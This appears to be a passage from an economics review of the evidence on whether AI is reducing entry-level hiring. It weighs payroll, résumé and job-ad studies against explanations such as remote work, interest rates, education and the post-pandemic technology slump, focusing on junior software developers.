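The change also follows interest rates closely. If the statistical model leaves rates out, the period after ChatGPT appears to have a large effect on exposed occupations. When Frank and colleagues let the effect of AI exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's rate, the ChatGPT effect becomes too small to distinguish from zero. Interest rates make no difference in the Stanford table, but that test relies on how occupations responded to rates in the past. The claims test uses recent data to estimate how strongly exposed occupations respond,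 so the effect of anything else that rose in 2022 and stayed high could be wrongly attributed to interest rates.

Insurance claims also miss most graduates who cannot find a first job, since people who have never worked generally cannot claim, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They compared each graduating class's share of the most exposed jobs with its share of all jobs. If the class of 2021 took 4% of all jobs that began in a given month and 5% of the most exposed ones, it would be over-represented by 25%.

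New graduates are usually over-represented in AI-exposed jobs for the first few months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same stage, and were behind before ChatGPT came out. They were also under-represented in better-paid jobs, so the weakness was not specific to work that AI can do.

An apparent penalty for AI exposure among recent graduates was an artifact of job records that end in December 2024. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 whose first jobs were exposed to AI seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, whereas earlier graduates in exposed jobs had found work faster than theirs. But the recent classes had less time to find work before the records ended. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that began within twelve months for every class, the 2023 graduates in exposed jobs had also found work faster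 than their classmates.

Three of the five researchers are affiliated with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which produced the payroll study. Frank is also affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, and another researcher works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the profiles.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the decline began before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed quintile between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers could work from home and cooks could not. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17, which took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, came almost entirely afterward.

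The Stanford team argues that if the decline were only the pandemic hiring boom unwinding, it would have stopped at the pre-boom level, but it continued past it. That is a good reason to reject overhiring as the whole explanation. It is less persuasive as evidence for AI, because the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The gap fell by 13 points in about 29 months before the release and by 17 points in the 43 months after it, or roughly 5 points a year in both periods. Extending the 2020–2022 trend would have given a figure close to the actual one for 2026.

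AI could still have caused the later part of the fall, but it would have had to take over as the pandemic correction ended, and at about the same pace. Earlier AI tools do not explain the first part. GitHub's Copilot, which completes lines of computer code, became publicly available in June 2022, and could hardly have affected office administrators or engineers. There is also little evidence that employers cut hiring in anticipation of AI. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

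### Remote work

Remote work began before the decline and has lasted, so it is a more plausible cause of such a persistent change than interest rates. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work made beginners a worse investment for employers.

In their model, a firm hires a junior worker for what they produce now and what they will produce once trained. Suppose a trainee produces work worth $90,000 a year, earns $60,000, and takes up a tenth of the time of a senior colleague whose time is worth $200,000. The firm gains $10,000 a year, and after three years it has an experienced employee. If supervising the trainee over video calls takes 14% of the senior colleague's time, the gain drops to $2,000. If the trainee also learns more slowly and needs four years, the firm waits a year longer for the larger gain from an experienced employee. Experienced hires need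 less supervision, so remote work shifts hiring toward them.

Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers who worked near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback than those who did not, and the difference was largest for younger and newer staff. They also cite an estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the increase in unemployment among young graduates since 2019.

Jobs that people can do at home are mostly jobs that AI can help with. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by remote work and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. In a study that measures only AI exposure, an apparent effect of AI may therefore come from remote work.

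To separate them, Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires who went into junior positions fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

They then estimated how much faster the junior share fell in occupations that score one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on each measure. On remote work, construction carpenters are about one standard deviation below the average and financial analysts about one above. When each measure is considered alone, a score one standard deviation higher goes with a larger fall in the junior share, by 1.69 points for remote work and 1.34 points for AI exposure. When both are included in the same calculation, the figure for remote work shrinks slightly, to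 1.42 points, and the figure for AI exposure drops to 0.41.

They also matched employers with similar occupations and compared those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with those that did not. The employers that advertised these jobs later shifted about one percentage point further away from juniors. The researchers could not run the same test on AI because no measure of AI adoption covers enough firms.

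When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed young workers shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found slower growth among exposed young workers in jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data rather than the statistical method.

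The payroll study defines juniors by age. Lambert and Schindler use data from Revelio Labs, which assigns workers one of seven seniority grades based on job title and career history, and count the lowest two grades as junior. A 40-year-old who retrains and starts at the bottom is junior only in their data. If firms kept hiring 24-year-olds but gave them higher titles such as "associate", only Lambert and Schindler's résumé data would show a decline in juniors.

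The studies also measure different outcomes. The main payroll figures count how many young people have jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measure juniors as a share of new hires. If a firm hires 50 juniors and 50 seniors one year, then 50 juniors and 60 seniors the next, its junior share falls from 50% to about 45% even though it hired just as many juniors. In Lambert and Schindler's data, junior hiring did fall, but senior hiring also rose.

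The two scores overlap so much that the calculation can attribute the effect of one to the other. To test for this, Lambert and Schindler simulated a world in which only AI mattered but its score contained as much random error as information. The calculation wrongly found a remote-work effect about 5% of the time. They also tried two measures of remote work and three of AI exposure, and the remote-work effect was negative in every combination. These are serious checks, but the simulation covers only random errors. It would not detect a consistent error in the AI scores, which could arise, for example, because they date from 2023 and miss what newer tools can do.

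Remote work may also have made it easier for firms to adopt AI. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces and made routine office tasks machine-readable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If that is right, Lambert and Schindler's test of remote employers would attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

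Lambert and Schindler limit their claim to the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025, and say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI on employment. The main cause matters for policy because firms can learn to train people remotely, while Lambert and Schindler think displacement by AI might call for wage subsidies or tax changes.

### Education

Adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree cuts the Stanford gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points, more than any other single adjustment.

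Education could be a confounder, a separate cause that is correlated with AI exposure. Students who spent part of college in online classes may have graduated with weaker skills, and employers may have responded by hiring fewer new graduates for every kind of work. Exposed occupations would then lose young workers faster because they employ more graduates; no occupation in the least exposed quintile has a college share above 35%. If this explanation is right, 9.1 is the better estimate.

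AI may also have a larger effect on jobs with more college graduates because language models are good at what people learn from textbooks. If so, adjusting for college share would hide part of AI's effect, much as a study of smoking would find little harm if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs, and 17.9 would be the better estimate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped occupations by the share of workers with degrees. In those where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment has fallen overall, and the occupations more exposed to AI have done only slightly worse than the less exposed ones. This suggests a problem that affects graduates generally. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and the same split appears among workers up to age 30. A problem specific to graduates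 can't explain that split.

Other economists think the focus on graduates is a mistake. Ozimek and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, point out that the rise in graduate unemployment is misleading because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and young people without degrees have stopped looking in larger numbers. They found that the share of all 22-to-25-year-olds with a job had fallen for both graduates and people without degrees, and slightly more for those without degrees. The result is nearly the same if they leave out people still in school.

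They conclude that the puzzle is about youth, not degrees. AI could replace some workers without degrees, such as those in call centers and data entry, but these jobs employed only about 3% of young workers between 2018 and 2021. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen by similar amounts among young graduates and young people without degrees over the past two to three years, even though the graduates work in occupations far more exposed to AI.

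These comparisons are good evidence against AI as the main cause of young people's troubles across the economy. They are weaker evidence about exposed occupations, because they group people by education rather than occupation. Also, if graduates who can't find office jobs take work in shops and restaurants, as the Census Bureau's research on new graduates suggests, some people without degrees will lose out on jobs that AI hasn't affected. The comparisons also count against the theory that colleges turned out weaker graduates, since that should have hurt graduates more than everyone else.

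Adjusting for interest rates, remote work and college share together removes about ten points of the gap and leaves 8.0. The margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to an advantage of about 3, so the data are consistent with both no effect of AI exposure and the full unadjusted gap. College share alone accounts for nearly nine of the ten points removed. How much other causes explain therefore depends mostly on whether education is a separate cause of the decline or the way AI produces it, and the payroll records are not enough to tell which.

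## The view that AI raises demand for professionals

Some economists argue that AI will raise demand for professionals, because people who get more done with it are worth more to employers. A weaker version of this view is that AI will not replace professionals. The evidence supports the weaker version better.

### Cheaper output and higher sales

When AI lets a company produce software with less labor, the software costs less to make. If the company then lowers its price, customers may buy more. Demand elasticity is the percentage rise in the amount bought when the price falls by one percent. A profession grows if sales rise by enough to more than make up for the labor saved on each unit.

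Suppose AI cuts labor per unit by 30%. Work that took 100 developers now takes 70, so employment holds only if sales rise by 43% (100 / 70 = 1.43). How elastic demand has to be depends on how much of the price is labor. If labor is the whole price, a $100 program now costs $70, and an elasticity of 1 is enough, because customers spend the same total as before and buy 43% more. If labor is half the price and other costs stay the same, the price falls only to $85, and the same 43% rise in sales takes an elasticity of about 2.2.

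The table shows how many developers the company would employ, starting from 100, at different elasticities.

| Demand elasticity | Labor is the whole price | Labor is half the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 76 |
| 1 | 100 | 82 |
| 2 | 143 | 97 |
| 3 | 204 | 114 |

These figures assume that wages stay the same and that the company passes the whole saving on to customers. If it keeps the saving as profit, prices and sales stay the same, and it needs only 70 developers. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas therefore treats demand elasticity as one of two variables that decide whether exposed workers gain or lose. Even when AI makes people more productive, he expects large layoffs in any sector where lower prices don't increase sales.

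In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026), James Bessen of Boston University argues that demand for software has grown faster than developers' productivity for decades. He divides inflation-adjusted American software output by the number of developers and finds that output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output has grown faster, by about 9.3% a year. At that rate, even if each developer produces 6.0% more each year, employers need about 3% more developers every year. The number of developers also kept rising over those two decades as they gained cloud computing, automated testing and open-source code.

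Bessen calls the figures since 2022 only suggestive, because the series is short. They show that software output grew faster than productivity, but they do not measure elasticity, or how strongly demand responds to price. Demand for software would probably have grown anyway as more businesses moved online. If much of the growth had causes other than lower prices, a sudden jump in productivity might not bring a matching jump in sales.

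Demand can also stop growing much as prices fall. Bessen writes that machines removed most of the labor from making cloth in the 19th century, but textile employment kept growing because cheaper cloth sold so much better. By the mid-20th century people had enough cloth, and further price cuts raised sales only a little. He thinks the same could eventually happen to software, and that occupations with less elastic demand could lose many jobs sooner.

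### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The elasticity argument assumes that employers can collect the labor saving from AI. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu question this in a 2026 book, *Messy Jobs*, and in a formal model. Employers hire people to do jobs, they argue, and the tasks in a job may be hard to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. If an employer can split that task off cheaply, the bundle is weak, and the human job shrinks to the other task. If splitting it off is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI helps the worker, who keeps both tasks. Even workers in weak bundles lose work only if demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic.

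Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, an essay by Garicano, gives three reasons why a bundle can be strong:

- Nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a billing error may turn into a difficult dispute, and handing callers back and forth between AI and people is costly.
- Doing one task makes a worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
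- When several contributors produce something together, it is hard to tell who caused a mistake. Banks, regulators and clients want a person who is answerable for the result.

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne put the probability that computers would automate accountants and auditors at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow 5% through 2034. It projects a 6% decline over the same period for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, who record transactions and reconcile ledgers. Garicano's explanation is that the clerk's work is a weak bundle, while the accountant also interprets the law for a particular client and signs the audit.

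Technology can make the professionals who remain more valuable while greatly reducing their number, as it did with travel agents. Online booking took over their searching and ticketing, and their employment is more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The remaining agents moved to wealthier clients and more elaborate trips, and average weekly earnings in the industry rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average.

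Garicano also points to a Chinese customer service firm that still depends on human agents two years after it adopted a specialized AI model. But employment of young customer service workers has fallen in the American payroll records, so a strong bundle of tasks may protect a job without protecting new applicants for it.

### Radiologists since 2016

The best-known failed forecast about AI and professional work is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten.

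AI has become common in medical imaging. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American regulators have cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, a few of which are allowed to operate without a physician reading the image. Yet radiology residency programs, which train new doctors in the specialty, offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis, and that some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

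Radiologists also check findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent a case is, talk to surgeons and sign the report. Garicano, Li and Wu treat radiology as a model case of a strong bundle of tasks. The example is good evidence that a profession can grow even when AI can do its most recognizable task, but weaker evidence that AI caused the growth, since an aging population needs more scans.

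Law and regulation also protect radiologists more than most professionals. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* lists AI products, such as Aidoc and HeartFlow FFRct, that patients may not legally use on their own. A patient therefore can't buy the AI's reading instead of a radiologist's, but a small business can legally use a coding agent instead of hiring a programmer. Unlike many professions, radiology also keeps its beginners because hospitals cannot get new radiologists without training residents, while a software company can leave the training to its competitors.

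Garicano himself thinks a strong bundle can weaken. In a July 2026 talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he argued that the real threat to workers is unbundling. If coordinating people and AI becomes cheap, employers can split off more of each job and leave little of it. Many more people could do what remains, and pay would fall.

### Moving effort to tasks AI does badly

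When AI takes over part of a job, the worker can spend the time on the rest of it. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, built a model of this process and tested it on American firms. In the model, AI changes employment in an occupation through three channels:

- The average improvement across the occupation's tasks reduces employment, because software replaces labor. More productive workers also make the occupation's output cheaper, so the firm uses more of it. Employment falls only if firms can swap software for labor within a task more easily than they can swap one occupation's work for another's.
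- The unevenness of the improvement raises employment. The model measures this as the variance across tasks, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. If AI does one task very well and the others badly, workers move their time to the others and produce more overall.
- Growth of the firm raises employment in all its occupations, if AI makes the firm more productive and it sells more.

Suppose two jobs each have four equally important tasks, and each task has a score for how much AI improves it. In one job, every task scores 0.25. In the other, one task scores 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 in both, but the variance is 0 in the first job and 0.19 in the second. The model predicts that the first job will lose more workers, because they can't move to tasks that AI doesn't improve.

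To measure these quantities, Hampole and colleagues searched LinkedIn profiles for employees who build AI tools and used a language model to extract what each tool does. They compared these descriptions with the official list of tasks for each occupation, and counted a tool as relevant to a task if the two were among the 5% of pairs with the most similar wording. This gave an average exposure and a variance for each occupation in each publicly traded firm from 2014 to 2023.

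Firms that adopt AI may have been growing anyway, so the researchers estimated AI's effect using the universities from which each firm had traditionally hired. When those universities produce more AI graduates, the firm can adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons that probably have little to do with its own prospects.

When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When the unevenness of its exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share rose by about 7.5%. Occupations with higher average exposure usually have more uneven exposure too, so unevenness offsets part of the loss in many jobs. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones, but AI-adopting firms grew faster, which slightly more than made up for the decline.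 Business, financial and engineering occupations did worst, and their share of employment fell by nearly 2%.

These results are good evidence that AI can have large effects on tasks but small effects on jobs. They provide little evidence about the total number of jobs, because the method compares occupations with one another and cannot detect a change that affects all of them. Firms that adopt AI may also have grown partly at the expense of rivals.

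The data on adoption end in 2023, so they mostly cover older, narrower AI, such as programs that forecast sales or detect fraud. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI, but the balance could shift. Suppose a job has four tasks and AI masters them one at a time, with its score on each going from 0 to 1. The variance of the scores is 0.19 after one task, 0.25 after two, 0.19 after three and 0 after four, while the average score keeps rising. Unevenness therefore protects workers most when AI can do about half of the job, and the protection disappears as AI learns the rest.

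### Why coding agents have not replaced software engineers

Software engineering is a useful test because AI can already do much of the coding. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build, designing and writing the code, and delivering a product that engineers have tested and can answer for. They argue that AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two mostly unchanged.

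A 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers suggests how much time the middle layer takes. According to figures quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they spent about 15% of a typical day writing or reading code and 14% debugging, compared with 15% in meetings and 10% on email. If AI did all the coding and debugging instantly and nothing else changed, each program would take 29% less labor, close to the 30% in the example above. A developer would then produce about 40% more, but developers would still have to do the other 71% of the work.

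In practice, engineers have to supervise the agents and check their code. In one dataset of volunteer open-source developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in what the developers saved.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide better evidence in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Narayanan and Kapoor report from the same study that lines of code rose about eightfold but software releases rose by only 30%.

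The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort. The two are therefore mainly complements, and AI-written code is of limited use without people to review and integrate it.

Across four major app marketplaces, however, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have many processes that software could handle. That is plausible, but the rise in business demand is a forecast. The app data are so far the more direct test of whether a large increase in cheaper software attracts more users.

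Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they had put to use. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. By late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers.

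Employers have reasons to leave that box unchecked, and layoffs are a poor measure of an effect that comes mainly through reduced hiring, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They also accept the finding by Crane and Soto, the Federal Reserve economists, that coder employment has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. They suggest that some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses, which the data do not count. Even so, the finding is a problem for the strong version of the view, because if AI raised demand for coders, their employment should have grown faster, not more slowly.

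Their forecast depends on the first and third layers staying thick. They expect people to keep the harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones, and they argue that laws and professional norms can keep people accountable for what they deliver even if AI becomes reliable. The future of the third layer therefore depends partly on political choices, and companies competing on cost may oppose keeping people accountable.

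### Growth without beginners

A profession can grow while employing fewer beginners. Suppose a software company has 75 senior developers and 25 juniors. Juniors earn three-quarters as much as seniors, so they account for a fifth of the wage bill. AI halves the junior time that each product needs and leaves senior time unchanged. If the price equals the labor cost, it falls by 10%. With a price elasticity of demand of 2, sales rise by about 23%. The company now needs 93 seniors but only 15 juniors. Its staff has grown from 100 to 108, but it employs about 40% fewer juniors.

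The company could keep all 25 juniors only if a 10% price cut doubled its sales, which would require a demand elasticity of about 6.6. When AI saves the labor of one small group, the price falls only slightly, so that group gains little from higher sales. Bessen's record of growing developer employment therefore cannot establish what has happened to juniors.

Bundling can have the same result. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows in a model that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Many beginners' jobs consist largely of such tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a similar division in American statistics. The number of programmers, who mainly carry out other people's designs, has long been shrinking, while the number of engineers, who manage more of the process, has grown. They expect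 seniority to affect which engineers gain or lose. Garicano calls the disruption of junior career ladders real, though he disagrees with Dario Amodei about whether half of entry-level office jobs will disappear.

Demand for legal work may respond less to lower prices than demand for software does. A company facing one lawsuit needs only one defense, however cheap lawyers become, but it can usually find another process to automate when software gets cheaper. Lower fees could still bring in people who now go without a lawyer, but the rules that protect lawyers from replacement limit this growth, because requiring a licensed person to check every document keeps the price up. Bessen gives no elasticity for legal services, and without one we can't calculate whether cheaper legal work will mean more lawyers or fewer.

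## What has happened to junior software developers

Software is the best place to test the three views, because workers in computer and mathematical occupations use AI more than any others. If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, employment of junior developers should be falling relative to that of senior ones, and the gap should be widening faster than in jobs where AI does less. If AI raises demand for professionals, the number of developers should be growing at least as fast as it did before ChatGPT. But software also went through a boom and a slump between 2020 and 2023, which could have reduced entry-level hiring even without AI.

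### The total number of coders

The number of coders in the United States is still rising, but much more slowly than before. Crane and Soto measured it using about eleven years of Current Population Survey data, ending in early 2026. They counted as coders everyone in occupations where O\*NET rates the importance of programming above 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. The group includes software developers, programmers, web developers, database administrators and a few smaller occupations such as physicists. In 2022 it made up 3.7% of American employment, or about 5.8 million people.

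Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before November 2022, while total private employment grew by about 1.3%. Since then, coder employment has grown by about 1% a year.

A slump in the industries that employ coders could have caused this. At least a third of coders work for firms that design computer systems for other companies. If those firms lose customers, they cut coders along with accountants and receptionists, whether or not AI has changed anything. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how coder employment would have moved if only the fortunes of each industry had changed:

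1. For each month, they took the share of all coders who worked in each industry.
2. They measured how fast each industry's employment grew, leaving out the coders themselves. Otherwise a fall in coding jobs would make the industry look weak, especially in computer systems design, where 45% of workers are coders.
3. They multiplied each industry's growth by its share of coders and added up the results. The sum is how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had stayed a constant share of every industry's workforce.
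4. They chained the monthly rates into a series, and tested whether actual coder employment fell behind that series faster after November 2022 than before.

Suppose 60 of every 100 coders work for software contractors and 40 for banks. Over a year, the contractors' other staff grows by 5% and the banks' by 1%. If coder jobs grew at the same rates, coder employment would grow by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4%. If it grows by only 1.4%, something that affected coders but not their colleagues reduced that growth by two percentage points.

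The table gives the results in percentage points a year. Industries count as coder-heavy if more than a tenth of their workers are coders.

| | Coder growth before November 2022 | Change since | Change since, adjusted for industry growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
| Coder-heavy industries | 6.1 | −6.2 | −3.6 |
| Other industries | 3.9 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Weak industry growth explains less than a fifth of the slowdown across all industries but more than two-fifths in the coder-heavy ones, so the technology slump accounts for much of the slowdown there. The other industries grew faster after 2022 than before, but their coders did not share in that growth.

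Before ChatGPT, coders were already falling behind their colleagues by about one point a year, and most of that decline came after the pandemic began. The 3.2 points are in addition to it. Crane and Soto ran the same test on the occupations whose tasks people bring to Claude least and found no consistent change after November 2022.

The calculation misses jobs that AI creates by helping an industry grow. Crane and Soto give the example of bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, but they also made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them, partly because regulations changed. The number of tellers stayed roughly flat from 1980, but the calculation shows a large loss relative to banking's growth. The raw total of coding jobs is a fairer test of the claim that AI raises demand, because it would include any jobs created this way. Growth in that total has slowed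 too, so if cheaper software has created work for coders, it has not yet created enough to restore the earlier growth.

### How much weight the total can bear

A shortfall of 3% a year adds up to about 500,000 jobs over three years (5.8 million × (1 − 0.97³)). Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs. Many of the missing coders will have found work in other occupations, and some may still write code under another title, because AI may be spreading programming into jobs such as management.

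The shortfall is also too large to consist only of people in their early twenties. About 7.6% of American workers are aged 22 to 25. If the same is true of coders, only about 440,000 are in that age group, and even a fall of a fifth would account for fewer than 90,000 of the missing jobs. Some of the other jobs would have gone to people who would have started in 2023 and have since turned 26. But if the estimate is right, employment of experienced coders must also have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

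Crane and Soto find that the gap between actual and expected coder employment widened substantially only in mid-2024, which would fit firms adopting AI gradually. But a formal test for changes of trend puts the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. They suspect that the test fails to separate the end of the pandemic from a later change, and say the survey's samples are too small to settle the question.

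The result also depends on who counts as a coder. Making the group about a quarter smaller or larger left nearly all the estimates negative, but about half lost statistical significance. Coders' average pay shows no break in 2022. That may be because firms now employ fewer low-paid beginners, which raises the average even if nobody gets a raise.

Using payroll data, ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, whereas the household survey shows strong growth in coding jobs over the same period. The two sources define the occupation and collect data differently, so the level of employment is less certain than the slowdown.

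### Young and experienced developers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks software developers' employment by age. Its October 21, 2026 update shows a large decline since November 2022 among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth in the older groups.

News reports often put the fall in employment among the youngest developers at about 20%, as Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) did in October, but that figure appears to come from older data. The gap between young workers in occupations exposed to AI and those in less exposed ones has widened since the first version of the Stanford study in 2025.

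The age pattern is what we would expect if AI were replacing beginners. It does not prove that firms want more experienced developers, though, because the older group would grow through aging alone. The profession grew quickly for years, and a large group of developers who were 33 in 2022 is now 37.

Employment of customer service representatives has followed a similar pattern, falling noticeably in the two youngest age groups and growing in the others. Customer service did not share in the software boom, so this similarity is some evidence against explanations specific to the technology industry. Among stock clerks, whose work is less exposed to AI, employment trends differ little by age. Among home health aides, the youngest group has grown fastest.

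It also raises a problem for the AI explanation. If AI were the main cause, young people in computing should have done worse than young people in other exposed jobs, since computing workers use AI more. Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers narrows only from 19.3 to 19.0 points. This suggests that young computing workers did not do much worse than other exposed young workers, although they may be too few to move the average far. Leaving out technology firms narrows the gap to 16.6 points, so conditions in that industry may account for a few points of it.

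### Job ads for junior developers

Job ads let researchers separate junior openings from senior ones directly. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) studied 5.7 million American ads for software developers from January 2019 to March 2025. They counted an ad as junior if it asked for three years of experience or less, and as senior if it asked for four or more. Their main estimate compares the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after.

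Junior ads fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior ads. Adjusting for job title, city, firm size and industry mix barely changes the result.

The 14% decline in junior ads is relative to senior ads, which were also falling steeply. Crane and Soto cite data from the job site Indeed showing that openings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. If senior ads fell by 50%, junior ads would have fallen by 57%, because the share remaining would be 0.50 × 0.86 = 0.43. Of every 100 junior ads, 50 would have disappeared because of the general slump and 7 because employers had turned toward experienced staff.

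The researchers excluded ads that gave no experience requirement. The share of such ads grew from 30% in October 2022 to 35% a year later, so some beginner jobs may still have been advertised but no longer counted as junior. When the researchers predicted the missing requirements from the rest of each ad, they found similar results.

To check whether all technical employers were turning away from beginners, the study compared software developers with other computer and mathematical occupations. Junior job ads lost ground in those occupations too, but junior software ads fell by a further 11 to 13%. Many of the other occupations also use AI heavily, so the comparison may understate AI's effect on software. The extra fall may also reflect a technology slump that hit software hardest.

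They then repeated the analysis for mechanical engineers, who need similar degrees and earn similar salaries but do more hands-on work. The ratio of junior to senior job ads for these engineers did not change abruptly around November 2022. This is good evidence that employers had not turned against technical beginners in every field.

The comparison with mechanical engineers is weaker evidence about AI. Westby and colleagues chose mechanical engineering as an occupation that AI affects less, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues list it in their most exposed quintile. Junior mechanical engineers should have suffered too, according to the scores that most employment studies use. The scores may overstate how much AI can do for mechanical engineers, whose tools improved later than programmers' tools did. Or junior mechanical engineers may have done better because the profession mostly works outside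 the industries that boomed and then shrank.

The timing is as hard to explain as it is in the Census Bureau's hiring records, because ads for junior jobs fell behind almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. Ads change before headcounts, and Crane and Soto note that a firm expecting AI to do more work soon may freeze hiring in advance if hiring and firing are expensive. But the experiment that Frank and colleagues cite shows no sign of such a freeze. The first year's decline is therefore the hardest part to attribute to AI.

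### A higher bar for the same job title

Westby and colleagues argue that employers changed what an entry-level job is. If AI makes it cheap to produce the routine code that beginners usually write, a firm has less reason to hire someone who can write nothing else, even if AI also makes that person faster. They expect the change to appear first in job ads, because rewriting an ad is easier than reorganizing a team.

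The average experience employers asked for in software job ads rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years in the third quarter of 2023, about four months more. Employers may have advertised more senior titles, or asked for more experience under the same titles.

To separate the effect of changing experience requirements from that of a changing mix of job titles, Westby and colleagues recalculated the average requirement twice. First they kept each title's pre-ChatGPT share of the ads and used the new experience requirements, which raised the average by about 0.35 years. Then they kept the old requirements and used the new shares, which raised it by only about 0.01 years. Suppose 70% of ads are for a "software engineer" with 4 years of experience and 30% are for a "lead engineer" with 8, an average of 5.2 years. If employers start asking software engineers for 4.5 years,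 the average rises to 5.55, even though the mix of titles hasn't changed.

A weak job market could also have raised experience requirements. Modestino and other economists found in earlier research that employers raise their requirements when workers are plentiful and relax them when workers are scarce. Technology companies laid off many experienced developers in 2022 and 2023, so employers could ask for more experience and still fill their jobs. The rise in requirements is therefore consistent with either explanation, AI or a weak job market.

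The evidence on skills is thinner. For each skill, Westby and colleagues calculated the percentage of ads listing it that were for junior jobs, then compared the November 2023 figure with a straight-line projection from the year before ChatGPT. Junior ads made up 16.7% of those listing problem solving, against a projected 13.1%, and 16.8% of those listing machine learning, against a projected 33.5%. The researchers conclude that the remaining junior jobs shifted toward skills that complement AI, such as communication and attention to detail.

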